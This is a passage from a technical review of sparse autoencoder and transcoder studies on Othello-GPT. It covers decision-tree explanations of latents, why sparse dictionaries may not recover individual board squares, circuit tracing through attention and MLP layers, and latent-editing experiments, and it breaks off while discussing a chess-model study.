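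The earlier tests, such as coverage, use a latent to detect the state of a square, whereas this one uses the properties to predict the latent. A latent for "D5 is mine and C4 is theirs" has low coverage of D5, but a tree with two questions describes it perfectly. A dictionary could have a perfect tree for every latent and still leave out most squares, so the results don't directly measure how much of the board it recovers.

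Some of the rules are very simple:

- Autoencoder latent 1743 in layer 2 fires until somebody plays on square 16.
- Transcoder latent 3534 in layer 4 fires when square 8 holds an opponent's disc (F1 0.959).
- Transcoder latent 1700 in layer 1 fires when there are at least 28 discs and fewer than three legal moves, so it detects the end of the game.
- Transcoder latent 4349 in layer 2 fires when all four corners and three of the edges are full. It has 29 duplicates.

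Zhang calls latents like 1743 sequence trackers because they record that a move has not occurred yet, which is the same as detecting that the square is empty. Such latents appear among the examples from layers 0 to 3. All nine of Huben's good latents also detected empty squares.

The table gives the percentage of latents whose tree has an F1 above 0.99 or 0.90. It leaves out dead latents and those with too few examples.

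| Layer | Transcoder, above 0.99 | Transcoder, above 0.90 | Autoencoder, above 0.99 | Autoencoder, above 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58.1 | 84.9 | 35.8 | 50.2 |
| 1 | 16.7 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 61.1 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 67.5 | 20.7 | 63.8 |
| 3 | 4.9 | 48.7 | 15.4 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 57.6 | 10.2 | 59.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 70.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |

The share of nearly perfect descriptions falls with every layer, from 58.1% to 1.8% for the transcoders and from 35.8% to 6.8% for the autoencoders. Zhang concludes that early layers contain simple facts and later layers complex combinations. With the looser standard of 0.90, the fall mostly disappears. The layer 5 transcoder then has a higher share than those in layers 2 to 4, and the autoencoders' share changes little before the last layer.

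The looser standard is not necessarily better, because a tree can fit well and still be too complicated to understand. A tree ten questions deep can have over a thousand endpoints. In the layer-4 transcoder, 74% of the latents that count as interpretable needed trees of depth 5 to 10, and Zhang writes that most of the good fits in layer 5 are not really understandable either. The decline is therefore real for short, exact rules, but a computer can still largely predict how the later latents respond to the board.

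Some of the unexplained latents are necessary for the model's accuracy. Zhang removed the least active transcoder latents until accuracy began to fall. Of those that remained, 150 of 291 in layer 0 had a tree scoring above 0.99, compared with only 2 of 800 in layer 5.

The scores would probably be lower on ordinary games, because each latent was on in half of the sampled positions. Suppose a latent is on in 1% of ordinary positions, and its tree is right 99% of the time both when the latent is on and when it is off. The tree's F1 is 0.99 on a balanced sample but only 0.66 on ordinary positions, where false positives are as common as true positives and precision is therefore 50%.

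### The latents that no tree explains

A decision tree can fail because the rule is too complicated for it or because the list of properties lacks what the latent responds to. To tell these apart, Zhang also fitted a random forest to each latent. A random forest combines decision trees, 100 in this case, and can capture more complicated rules from the same properties. If the forest succeeds where the single tree failed, the tree was too simple, and if both fail, Zhang infers that a property is missing.

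| Result at an F1 above 0.9 | Transcoder latents | Autoencoder latents |
|---|---|---|
| Both succeed | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| Only the forest succeeds | 13.3% | 7.7% |
| Both fail | 13.1% | 20.0% |

In the few remaining cases, only the single tree succeeds, usually because the forest overfits a small sample. Zhang concludes that better properties would help more than a stronger classifier.

These figures conflict with the earlier ones. Both methods reportedly succeed for 70.3% of the autoencoder latents, so at least that share should have a tree above 0.90, but the layer-by-layer counts give only 49.8% (3,441 of 6,913). The gap is smaller for the transcoders, where the counts give 66.7% and the share should be at least 70.9%. The thesis doesn't explain the difference, which may come from a second run with different samples. The properties could therefore fail to describe well over 20% of the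 autoencoder latents.

A forest's failure also doesn't prove that a property is missing. Some latents fired on only a few dozen of the sampled positions, which gives the forest little to learn from. Others may respond to a weighted sum, for example by firing when enough of a dozen squares are mine, and trees approximate sums badly because each split tests only one property.

Zhang argues that the remaining difficulty must lie in the transformer's own representations, because its predictions hardly change when the dictionaries are in place. This doesn't follow, because two dictionaries can preserve the predictions equally well and still divide the same activations into different latents, some easier to describe than others.

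The thesis also compares its results with those of Singh and colleagues, who fitted trees to the neurons of the 8-by-8 model without a dictionary. Their trees described nearly half of the layer-5 neurons with an $R^2$ above 0.7. Zhang takes the F1 scores above 0.99 as a sign that sparse training removes a limit on how well one can describe single neurons. But $R^2$ measures how well the trees predict the strength of a neuron's activation, whereas F1 only measures how well they predict whether a latent is on or off, which is easier. Also, few latents in the last layer reach an F1 of 0.99.

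At least one gap in the list of properties may be easy to close. The list covers how many legal moves there are and how they are spread over the board, but apparently not whether a particular square is a legal move. He et al. found many latents in the last MLP of their model that respond to this. A tree that describes such a latent from the contents of squares has to check every line along which the move could flank discs, which quickly uses up its ten questions. Adding 32 properties, one for each playable square on the small board, would reduce this to a single question.

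## Why sparse training may not give one latent per square

Many of the latents that researchers have described respond to several squares at once, and there are four proposed explanations. Encoding squares in combination may lower the sparsity penalty, too many square states may hold at once for a sparse code, Othello boards may contain patterns that are more efficient to encode than individual squares, and later layers may no longer need the board state. More than one of these can be true, and published results already test parts of each.

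### Combinations can cost less than single squares

The first explanation is that one latent for a common combination of features can have a lower L1 penalty than separate latents for each feature. Joseph Bloom raised this in his comment on Huben's report, and Demian Till made the same argument about autoencoders in general in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024).

In the earlier example with two squares, A and B are each mine on half of all boards, independently of each other. Suppose Othello-GPT adds a vector $a$ to its activation when A is mine and a vector $b$ when B is mine, where $a$ and $b$ are orthogonal unit vectors. A dictionary with one latent per square reconstructs the activation perfectly, and so does a dictionary with three latents for "both", "only A" and "only B".

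| Board | Share of boards | One latent per square: number active | Sum of activations | Combination latents: number active | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both mine | 1/4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Only A mine | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only B mine | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.85 |

The 1.41 is $\sqrt{2}$, the length of $a + b$. Each latent's direction must have length 1, so the "both" latent needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ to produce that vector. A standard encoder can compute these latents exactly:

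$$f_{\text{both}} = \sqrt{2}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x + b\cdot x - 1), \qquad f_{\text{only A}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(a\cdot x - b\cdot x).$$

The combination latents therefore reduce L0 by 25% and the L1 penalty by 15%, at the price of one extra latent.

The saving grows with more squares, but so does the number of latents. The next table divides 60 such squares into groups and gives each group one latent for every pattern of "mine" except the one in which no square is mine.

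| Squares per group | Latents needed | Average number active | Average sum of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 2 | 90 | 22.5 | 25.6 |
| 3 | 140 | 17.5 | 22.4 |
| 4 | 225 | 14.1 | 20.1 |
| 6 | 630 | 9.8 | 16.8 |
| 10 | 6,138 | 6.0 | 13.2 |

Real squares have three states, so the number of patterns grows faster. If "empty" needs no latent, a dictionary of 1,024 latents has room for groups of three squares, and one of 8,192 has room for groups of six. The published dictionaries were therefore large enough to include combinations. A small dictionary still limits which combinations are worth a latent. The "both" latent reduces L1 by 0.59 each time it fires, so its average benefit depends on how often the combination occurs. Till expected that latents for common combinations might leave no room for some rare features.

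Correlation between neighbouring squares further lowers the sparsity penalty for combination latents. If A and B are in the same state on 80% of boards, with "both" and "neither" equally common, the combination latents have an average L0 of 0.60 and an average L1 of 0.77. With one latent per square, both averages are still 1.0.

Bloom pointed out that if this explanation is right, several latents together should classify squares well even if single latents don't. Karvonen and colleagues later reported a board reconstruction score of 0.95, which confirms this prediction. However, any code that spreads the board over precise latents would score well, whatever caused the spreading. Bloom had proposed a different test, using probes limited to a few latents each. Nobody seems to have published such a test for Othello-GPT, so we don't know whether reading a square such as D5 takes three latents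 or fifty.

Other results fit the penalty argument less well. Under p-annealing's final penalty, the two codes in the example score 1.0 and 0.77, so the advantage of combinations rises from 15% to 23%. If only the penalty mattered, p-annealing should produce fewer latents for single squares, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it improved coverage. Autoencoders trained with Quaisley's smoothed L0 penalty also recovered more square states than those trained with the standard one (38 compared with 29). These methods may help training in some other way that outweighs the lower penalty on combinations.

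### Combinations in a toy model

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) tested the argument on data with known features. Each example had one feature from each of two sets of two, much like an object with a shape and a colour. A small network compressed the four features into two dimensions, storing the two features of each set in opposite directions. Autoencoders trained on those two dimensions mostly learned the four possible combinations instead of the four individual features.

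In the first experiment, both features in an example always had the same strength, and only one of five autoencoders learned even a single feature on its own. When the strengths varied independently, almost all of them learned pairs. When 75% of the examples contained only one feature, the autoencoders learned the separate features more often, but not reliably. Till had suggested penalizing latents whose directions are not at right angles. This didn't help because the pairs' directions are the single features' directions rotated by 45 degrees, so the angles between them are the same.

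These data resemble two occupied Othello squares, A and B, if "mine" and "theirs" point in opposite directions. A dictionary with separate latents for "A is mine", "A is theirs", "B is mine" and "B is theirs" would always have two active, with an L1 of 2. A dictionary with one latent for each of the four joint states would have one active, with an L1 of 1.41. Both dictionaries contain four latents, so representing the joint states doesn't require a larger dictionary in this case.

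One reader argued that the autoencoders had not failed, because the same points in a plane can be described with many pairs of axes, and the activations contain no information about which pair the researchers used to generate them. Another reader worked out the comparison above and noted that the directions of greatest variation in both main datasets were the diagonals, so we should expect an autoencoder to learn them. Anders accepted this criticism and came to doubt that two sets of features were a good way to study the problem. The experiment shows that L1 training can return combinations where a researcher expects single features, but it doesn't show that the single features were the right answer.

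Anders and colleagues expected the effect to disappear when each set contains many features, because each pair then becomes rare. Each Othello square has only three states, so this would not help much here. Anders and colleagues also did not test data with more than two sets, and the Othello board is more like 64 sets.

Till also noticed that many of the toy autoencoders had not reached the lowest possible loss. One could check whether the same is true for Othello-GPT by building a dictionary from the probe directions, training extra latents for whatever the board doesn't explain, and comparing its loss with that of an ordinary dictionary of the same size. If the probe-based dictionary had the lower loss, training would have missed a better solution. If it had the higher loss, the training objective itself would favor something other than one latent per square. Nobody seems to have made this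 comparison.

### The board may be too dense

Researchers expect sparse autoencoders to recover a model's features only if few features are active at a time, as *A is for Absorption* (2024) notes. The Othello board fits this condition poorly. Each of its 64 squares is always in one of three states, so 64 of the 192 possible square states hold at any position, and an average square state holds on a third of all boards.

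A decoder bias could reduce this number. If the bias contains the vector for an empty board, only occupied squares need active latents, about 34 on average over a game. But dictionaries don't seem to take full advantage of this. Zhang's autoencoders have a decoder bias and still contain latents that fire while a particular square is empty.

The table compares both codes with the number of latents that were active in real dictionaries.

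| Dictionary | One latent per square | One latent per disc | Latents actually active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huben, layer 6 | 64 | about 34 | 122 |
| Quaisley, ordinary top-k, layer 3 | 64 | about 34 | 85 |
| Cao and colleagues, matched for sparsity, layer 5 | 64 | about 34 | 184 to 260 |
| Zhang, 6-by-6 board, layers 0 to 4 | 36 | about 20 | 22.9 to 45.4 |
| Zhang, 6-by-6 board, layer 5 | 36 | about 20 | 256.1 |

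On the full-sized board, all these dictionaries had enough active latents for one per square. Othello-GPT also represents the latest move, flipped discs and legal moves, but even if these took another 20 or 30 latents, the total would still be below Huben's 122 active latents. A shortage of active latents therefore doesn't explain why most squares lacked a good detector. The dictionaries also don't seem to encode groups of squares efficiently, since that would take fewer active latents than one per square. They probably describe the same squares several times with overlapping latents.

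The L1 penalty can still favour combinations of squares when L0 is high, because it penalises total activation and doesn't limit the number of active latents. Ordinary top-k training limits that number and has no L1 penalty. With 85 latents allowed to be active, Quaisley's best top-k dictionary still had good detectors for only 34 of the 180 square states. Those 85 were enough for one latent for each of the 64 squares, but combining squares would have left more latents for other information and so reduced the reconstruction error.

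Bloom also predicted that latents would fire too rarely to match the probe directions one to one, and suggested comparing the two distributions of firing rates. Huben didn't publish that comparison, but his averages agree with the prediction. His latents fired on 12% of boards on average. If a state holds on a third of boards, a latent that fires this often and never by mistake can catch at most 36% of its cases, which gives an AUROC of 0.68. A few latents may fire much more often than the average.

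*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that BatchTopK autoencoders mix correlated features if L0 is too low and also mix features if it is too high. It gives a method for estimating the right value and concludes that most autoencoders used on language models have an L0 that is too low. In Othello, L0 may instead be too high, although there is reason to doubt this because Quaisley's methods found similar numbers of square states at very different levels of sparsity. Nobody seems to have applied the paper's method to Othello-GPT.

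The strongest evidence that sparsity is a real limit comes from the smaller board. In layer 4, linear probes classified 98.0% of squares correctly, but Zhang's autoencoder had only 22.9 active latents on average, too few for one per square. Zhang also reports that the dictionaries used about 15 latents on simple positions and about 40 on complex ones in the middle of the game. If each disc had its own latent, the number of active latents would instead keep rising until the end of the game. These dictionaries were trained to preserve the model's predictions, so the number of active latents may depend on how hard the next moves are to predict.

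Zhang first tried TopK but abandoned it because it made the latents much harder to interpret. TopK forces the same number of latents to be active at every position, however little there is to represent. This would also be a problem for a code with one latent per disc, which needs far fewer active latents at the start of a game than at the end.

### Patterns in the games

A reader of Huben's report suggested that boards may contain patterns sparser than single squares. If long runs of one colour are common, a latent for a whole run could lower the loss. Under the same assumptions as before, representing a run of five discs with five square latents adds 5 to both L0 and L1, while using one run latent adds 1 to L0 and 2.24 to L1.

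Othello's rules produce runs of same-coloured discs, because every legal move flips at least one disc between two of the mover's own and so leaves a straight line of at least three. If autoencoders exploited these runs, we would expect latents like the one Huben found for five white discs from F2 to F6, and like those other researchers found for small groups of neighbouring squares. But nobody has measured what share of latents respond to runs, so these examples don't show that runs are the main reason some squares lack their own latent.

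The reader also inferred that if patterns in the data are most of the explanation, changing the training method should make little difference, but changing the data might make a lot. Only the prediction about the training method has been tested, and the result is mixed. Quaisley's sparse methods found between 21 and 45 square states, so the method matters somewhat, but none came close to 180. To test the prediction about the data, one could train an autoencoder on positions selected so that neighbouring squares match no more often than distant ones, and count the single-square detectors again.

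Such a test would require choosing the games carefully. Cao and colleagues found that a public file of 990,623 random games, which they used for their probes, was sorted and then cut off at a fixed size. As a result, one of the four opening moves occurs in only 10.8% of games instead of 25%. They warn that this imbalance can introduce an asymmetry into averages for particular squares that doesn't come from the model. Their autoencoders were trained on a different set of games.

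### Later layers may need legal moves more than squares

The fourth explanation is that the model needs the board less in later layers, once it has worked out the legal moves. Singh and colleagues describe Othello-GPT as first updating the board and then using it to predict legal moves. According to Cao and colleagues' summary of that work, neurons that check the flanking rule are concentrated in layers 5 and 6. This would explain why Huben found most of his good detectors at layers 2 and 3.

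Probes still read the board well in the last layers, but the signal there may be too weak for an autoencoder to represent. A short calculation shows where the limit lies. Suppose a square adds a signal of strength $m$ along its own direction, and the autoencoder represents it with a latent activation $f$. With squared error and an L1 penalty, the cost is

$$(m - f)^2 + \lambda f ,$$

which is lowest at $f = m - \lambda/2$, or at zero if $m$ is below $\lambda/2$. A weak signal therefore gets no latent at all, even if a probe can still read it.

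Signals too weak to be worth representing alone can still be worth representing together. If $m$ is $0.4\lambda$, one square falls below the limit of $0.5\lambda$, but two squares whose directions are at right angles have a joint strength of $0.57\lambda$, which exceeds it. As square signals fade, latents for combinations of squares could therefore replace latents for single squares. This would fit a commenter's observation that latents in later layers respond to several nearby squares, and the finding that dictionaries for later layers still recover the board well when many latents contribute. It remains a conjecture until someone measures how much of the activation's variance lies along the probe directions in each layer.

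The evidence that latents for legal moves take the place of latents for squares is weaker. He and colleagues found many latents for legal moves in the last MLP of their small model. But Huben looked for them at layer 6, where this explanation predicts them, and mostly found latents for empty squares, possibly because his model was undertrained. On the 6-by-6 board, probe accuracy falls slightly in the last layer, from 98.0% to 96.8%, and Zhang suggests that this layer specialises in the output. But the autoencoder there has 256 active latents on average and the board has only 32 playable squares, so most of those latents can't each represent a different legal move.

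### Whether a missing square counts as a failure

Bloom and Huben agreed that the analyst doesn't get to choose which features the model uses, but they disagreed about what to conclude when an autoencoder doesn't recover the squares. Bloom valued unsupervised methods for results that nobody expected. Researchers know the true features of a toy model because they put them there, but he thought it was a stretch to treat Othello squares as true features just because a probe can read them. The model might, for example, spread information about a square over several units. The only latents he clearly expected were those for legal moves.

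Huben was worried that an autoencoder could miss concepts that people understand, and asked what would happen if the model were an artificial general intelligence that people needed to interpret. Othello was useful to him because he could name the concepts in advance and check whether the method found them. He wanted researchers to find and use any change in training that could fix the problem.

Two of Bloom's arguments lead to different conclusions. If Othello-GPT doesn't use single squares as units, an autoencoder that leaves them out may be describing the model correctly. But his argument about the L1 penalty, which supports Huben's concern, applies even if the model does represent single squares. The autoencoder would then replace the model's features with combinations, and the missing squares would be an error of the method.

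Nanda and colleagues intervened on one square at a time, and their results favour the second reading. They show that single squares are meaningful units for the computation that follows, though perhaps not the only ones. Lee and colleagues, for example, describe squares and colours as separate concepts that combine. An ordinary autoencoder is trained without this evidence, because it learns only from the activations and not from how later layers use them.

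Zhang's autoencoders had access to information about how the model uses its activations, because Zhang trained them on the model's prediction error. Even so, Zhang describes a layer 4 latent for a single opponent disc, from a transcoder trained the same way, as a rare example of a one-question rule at that depth. This information was therefore not enough to produce a latent for every square, at least with so few latents active. Zhang did not calculate coverage, so we can't say whether it helped at all.

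## Tracing circuits between latents and testing them by intervention

A label such as "C3 has just flipped" describes when a latent fires, but not what inside Othello-GPT makes it fire or whether the predicted moves depend on it. He et al. traced several latents back to the moves that activated them. Zhang changed latents in the middle of a game and measured how the predictions shifted. Both found latents that do roughly what their labels suggest, but He et al. did not test whether their circuits affect the predicted moves, and Zhang tested latents in only one game.

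### Why the dictionaries describe what each layer writes

He and colleagues trained their dictionaries on the outputs of attention layers and MLPs because the residual stream is the sum of these outputs and the token's embedding. If latents describe each part, the input $x$ to any later layer is approximately one long sum of latents:

$$x \approx \sum_{m}\sum_{k} w_k^m d_k^m .$$

Here $m$ runs over the embedding and the earlier layers' outputs, $d_k^m$ is the direction of latent $k$ in the dictionary for $m$, and $w_k^m$ is that latent's activation. We can then ask how much each term contributes to what the later layer computes.

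Dictionaries trained on the residual stream make this harder. A single dictionary for all depths must represent activations that change a great deal from layer to layer. Separate dictionaries describe the stream before and after a layer in different sets of directions, so subtracting one description from the other doesn't show what the layer did. He and colleagues also considered training dictionaries on the MLP's hidden neurons, which they estimate would take 4 to 16 times as many dictionary parameters. Some of the resulting latents might have no effect, because the MLP's output matrix can map their directions to zero.

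### Splitting attention into contributions

An attention head selects which earlier positions to attend to and copies information from them. He et al. treat these two functions separately.

The copying part is called the value path. At position $i$, head $h$ gives each position $j$ a weight $A_{ij}^h$, multiplies the activation there by two fixed matrices, $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, and adds the weighted results together. All of this is linear once the weights are known. If $e_Y$ is the encoder vector of a latent $Y$ in the attention dictionary, then an earlier latent $k$ at position $j$ contributes

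$$A_{ij}^h \; e_Y^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h \,(w_k d_k)$$

to the activation of $Y$. For example, if the attention weight is 0.5, the earlier latent has an activation of 3, and one unit of its direction adds 0.8 to $Y$ after passing through the two matrices, the contribution is 0.5 × 0.8 × 3, or 1.2. The contributions from all latents, positions and heads, plus a bias, give the activation of $Y$ before the ReLU.

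The head chooses where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions, and a softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. The score depends on the activations at both positions, so it splits into contributions from pairs of latents:

$$x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} \approx \sum_{k}\sum_{l} c_k c_l \; d_k W_Q W_K^{\top} d_l^{\top},$$

where $k$ runs over the latents at position $i$, $l$ over those at position $j$, and $c$ stands for their activations. If 20 latents are active at each position, there are 400 pairs. With the roughly 1,000 active latents per position that He and colleagues estimate for their model, there could be up to a million.

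### Holding the MLP's gates fixed

An MLP isn't linear, so its output doesn't split into contributions in this way. Common activation functions, including ReLU and GELU, can be written as $z\,\sigma(z)$, the neuron's input times a gate that depends on that input. For ReLU the gate is 1 if the input is positive and 0 otherwise. He and colleagues compute every gate from the full input and then hold it constant. They call the result the approximate direct contribution (ADC) of an earlier latent:

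$$\mathrm{ADC}(c_k d_k) = e_Y^{\top} W_{\text{out}} \big[ (W_{\text{in}}\, c_k d_k) \odot \sigma(W_{\text{in}}\, x) \big].$$

$W_{\text{in}}$ and $W_{\text{out}}$ are the MLP's input and output matrices, and $e_Y$ is now the encoder vector of a latent in the MLP dictionary.

Consider an MLP with two ReLU neurons and two active latents, $a$ and $b$:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input from $a$ | 2 | 1 |
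| Input from $b$ | 1 | −3 |
| Total input | 3 | −2 |
| Gate | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of one unit of output on $Y$ | +1 | −1 |

Neuron 2 is off, so only neuron 1 contributes. The ADC of $a$ is 2 and the ADC of $b$ is 1, which add up to $Y$'s full activation of 3.

When $b$ is removed and the MLP is run again, neuron 1 drops to 2. Neuron 2, which $b$ had been holding down, now has an input of 1 and switches on, which lowers $Y$ by 1. Together, these changes lower $Y$ from 3 to 1. Removing $a$ instead has the same effect on $Y$, but ADC ranks $a$ twice as high as $b$ because it does not count $b$'s effect in keeping neuron 2 off. He et al. acknowledge this weakness.

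They also report a latent, L4M319 (number 319 in the MLP dictionary of layer 4), whose largest contributions come from the constant bias terms of two dictionaries rather than from latents. They suspect it is an "or" gate of the form $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. Once either input reaches 1, the ReLU outputs 0, and ADC attributes the whole output to the constant 1. Removing one input at a time doesn't identify both inputs either, because when both are present, removing one leaves the output unchanged.

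### What else the method leaves out

The value-path analysis treats the attention weights as fixed, so it misses a latent that matters because it makes a head attend to the right move, rather than because the head copies it. The analysis of attention scores can detect such a latent, but the softmax depends only on differences between scores. Adding 5 to every position's score, for example, leaves the attention weights unchanged. So a pair of latents can contribute a lot to one score without affecting where the head attends. He and colleagues acknowledge that they explain individual scores and not their relative strength.

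LayerNorm causes a similar problem. It divides the residual stream by its standard deviation before each attention layer and MLP. He and colleagues treat the standard deviation as a constant, which leaves the values on the actual input unchanged. But a strong latent can increase the standard deviation and so shrink everything else, and the method doesn't count that effect.

The sums omit whatever the dictionaries fail to reconstruct. This should matter little here, since reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the dictionaries were only weakly sparse as a result. In some of the later MLPs, the number of active latents came close to 128, the dimension of the activations. With that many terms, a complete account of one latent is very long, and there may be many other ways to split the same activation.

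### From three moves to a flipped disc

The clearest circuit that He and colleagues found computes a flip. In the example, White has just played B4 on move 8, flipping the black disc on C3, which lies diagonally between B4 and White's disc on D2. (These labels follow the paper's main text; one caption shifts them by a column.) The latent L1M379 is active and indicates that C3 has flipped and that C3 and D4 are both white.

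He and colleagues computed the ADC of every earlier latent to L1M379. The three largest contributors were latents in the output of the first attention layer. Each retrieves one of the three latest moves, which lie on one line: White's move 6, Black's move 7 and White's move 8. The heads that retrieve the moves also seem to supply the colours. Head 7 contributes to all three latents, and head 6 also contributes to one, L0A629. The MLP in layer 1 then combines the three latents, which together indicate a black disc between two white ones, and L1M379 fires.

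The first attention layer can supply the colours in this game because the discs are new. Black placed the disc on C3 only one move earlier, so it still belongs to the player who put it there. Later in a game, a disc on the line may have flipped several times, and the move list alone no longer gives its colour directly. The circuit therefore handles an easy case of flipping. He and colleagues say that their examples depend on particular inputs.

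They describe the MLP as an "and" gate, but the contributions can't establish this. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives 1 from each of three latents and has a bias of −2. It fires only when all three are active, and each then has an ADC of 1. With a bias of 0, any one latent is enough to make the neuron fire, but each still has an ADC of 1 when all three are active. Telling the two cases apart would require removing the latents one at a time. If the gate is an "and", removing any one of them should switch L1M379 off completely.

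### Copying the rest of the board

A second circuit starts where the first ends. L2A474, the most active latent in the attention output of layer 2 on the same input, represents six squares around D3. Its three largest contributors come from three different moves and between them cover all six squares:

| Contributor | Move it comes from | What it represents | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1M179 | 6 (White) | D2 is white | 5 |
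| L1M755 | 7 (Black) | Three squares on the diagonal from C2 to E4 are black | 2 |
| L1M379 | 8 (White) | C3 has flipped, and C3 and D4 are white | 5 |

In these examples, He and colleagues call a disc "mine" if it belongs to the player who has just moved, whereas the probes use the player to move next. The three black discs are therefore "mine" on move 7 and "theirs" on move 8, although they are still black. Information from White's own earlier move doesn't need to be converted in this way. This difference would explain why two heads are involved. He and colleagues suggest that head 5 attends to the current player's own moves and head 2 to the opponent's.

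In each case, a single head accounts for 110%, 105% or 113% of the total contribution. These shares exceed 100% because the other heads' small contributions sum to less than zero. The three contributors together supply only a small proportion of L2A474's activation. Most of the rest comes from other latents with the same or nearly the same meaning, so the published diagram shows one of many parallel paths.

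He and colleagues also explain how an attention head can find the opponent's moves. In layer 1, head 0 attends from each move to the opponent's moves. For one attention score, from token 14 to token 13, the largest contributions come from pairs that indicate a black move at token 14 and a white move at token 13. The position embedding, L0M847 and L0A659 indicate the white move, and the position embedding and L0A195 indicate the black move. Position alone usually indicates colour, because the players alternate unless one has to pass.

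### How far He and colleagues checked the circuits

Their one quantitative check compares ADC with direct patching, which removes an earlier latent from an MLP's input and recomputes that MLP. They took the three most active latents in each of the six MLP layers for each of ten games, 180 in all, and listed each method's five most important earlier latents for every one. The average overlap between the two lists, intersection divided by union, was 0.68. Two lists of five that share four entries have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67, so the methods typically agree on about four of the five.

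This is decent support for ADC as a way to find the main inputs of a strongly active latent. Removing a latent also tests causation, but here only for its effect on the MLP's output. He and colleagues did not remove L1M379 and run the rest of the model, so we don't know whether the model would then represent C3 as unflipped or whether the parallel latents would compensate. They present the method as an efficient alternative to removing latents, though their own comparison shows it needs about as much computation as direct patching. Its main advantage is that it avoids running the model on altered activations unlike those it produces in normal use.

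### Changing latents in the middle of a game

Zhang directly tested how latents affect predicted moves in the 6-layer transformer for the 6-by-6 board by inserting a dictionary at one layer, changing the activations of chosen latents, and running the later layers on the result.

This only makes sense because the dictionary does little damage by itself. With any one of the twelve dictionaries in place, legal moves still make up 99.3% to 99.6% of the model's top predictions, compared with 99.62% without. Zhang inserted them one at a time, so these results don't show what would happen with dictionaries at every layer at once. The measure can also miss large drops in a legal move's probability, because illegal moves start out with almost none and the legal move can still rank above them. When Singh and colleagues switched off neurons that support particular moves in the 8-by-8 model, those moves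 lost much of their probability, but a similar accuracy score only fell from nearly 100% to 99.4%.

Zhang chose latents with simple rules, mostly ones that a decision tree describes almost perfectly, and predicted what should happen if the model used them. Squares on the small board are numbered from 0 to 35.

| Dictionary | Change | Moves measured | Probability before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
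| Transcoder, layer 0 | Swap "the move is 32" and "the move is 18" | 17, legal only after 18 | 0.05% | 14.1% |
| Transcoder, layer 0 | Switch off "nobody has played 19", at one step | 19 | 40.5% | 21.4% |
| Transcoder, layer 1 | Switch off a latent with a complicated rule | All legal moves | 75.1% | 91.4% |
| Autoencoder, layer 2 | Switch off "nobody has played 16" | 16, at step 8 | 9.5% | 0.02% |
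| Transcoder, layer 4 | Switch off nine latents for the opponent's disc on 8 | 6, legal only without that disc | 0.02% | 7.4% |
| Autoencoder, layer 4 | Switch off ten latents for the opponent's disc on 20 | 2, 10, 23 and 32, legal only without that disc | 20.0% | 34.1% |

The edits to the record of moves work best. In the swap, the moves that are legal only after 32 also fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, so the model behaved almost exactly as if the other move had been played. Switching off "nobody has played 16" cut the probability of 16 by more than 90% at all 14 steps where it was legal. The latent for square 19 had a weaker effect when Zhang switched it off only at step 3, but switching it off at every step pushed 19 below 0.11% by steps 9 to 13. (The thesis's summary table gives 8.5% instead of 21.4% for this experiment, which may be the result at step 3 when the latent is off throughout.)

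Edits to the contents of squares were less complete. Removing the opponent's disc from square 8 should make moves 2 and 3 illegal and move 6 legal. But the combined probability of moves 2 and 3 only fell from 25.7% to 21.8%, about three times that of move 6, so the model still mostly followed the real board. When Nanda and colleagues edited a square with a probe direction, errors on the altered board nearly disappeared. However, they pushed the residual stream towards the new state at every layer, while Zhang only removed evidence for the old state, and only at one layer. Zhang also tried the same edit in layers 2 and 3, where it had almost no effect, perhaps because later layers recomputed the square or because other latents carried the same information.

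Zhang also had to switch off nine latents to edit square 8 and ten to edit square 20, but only one for "nobody has played 16". This fits the earlier tests, in which latents for empty squares were easy to find but information about who owned a disc was spread over many latents. Switching off only three of the nine latents raised the probability of move 6 to 5.6% and lowered that of moves 2 and 3 to 17.5%, so the nine did not all shift the probabilities in the same direction.

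Two of the baselines are odd. The four moves in the last row of the table should be legal only after the edit, but they had 20% of the probability before it. Either the model with the autoencoder was making an unusually large mistake at that step, or the set of moves is wrong. In a cleaner test on square 14, the probability rose from 1.1% to 21.8%. The other odd baseline is in layer 1, where the model with its transcoder gave only 75% of its probability to legal moves at step 3, far less than its accuracy would suggest. Switching off one latent raised this to 91%. Zhang takes this as a sign that not every latent helps at every step. But Zhang doesn't report what the original model predicts at that step, so the harmful latent could just as well be an error that the transcoder introduced.

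Zhang also switched off unrelated latents as controls, and the predictions barely changed. For square 8, the control switched off one latent, and the real test switched off nine. Switching off that one latent shifted the probability of moves 2 and 3 slightly, to 26.0%, so it was active, but nine unrelated active latents would have been a fairer comparison.

All six experiments use the same 32-move game, which is their main limitation. Zhang presents them as case studies because each latent has its own rule and fires in only a small share of games. The experiments are good evidence that particular latents can control predictions, and the swap of moves 32 and 18 is especially hard to explain any other way, but they don't give a success rate for latents in general.

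### Larger tests of edits on a chess model

In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) tested a much larger set of edits on a chess model, with poor results. They trained a 12-layer transformer on chess games and, for each layer, a gated sparse autoencoder with 12,288 latents. For each test position, they found the square from which the model was most likely to move a piece and tried to delete that piece from the model's internal representation of the board. They then measured how much probability the model gave to moves that would be legal if the piece were gone.

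The average was 88.8% with directions from ordinary linear probes and about 41% with directions built from the autoencoders. The abstract reports the latter as a 41% success rate, but the unedited model also scored 41.0%. This is because it put about 60% of its probability on its most likely move, which becomes illegal when the piece is gone, while the remaining moves mostly stay legal. The autoencoder edits essentially failed. Their improvement over the unedited model was statistically significant over some 400,000 edits but, as Davis and colleagues say, too small to matter.

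None of them changed a single latent, as Zhang did. Davis and colleagues built their directions in two ways:

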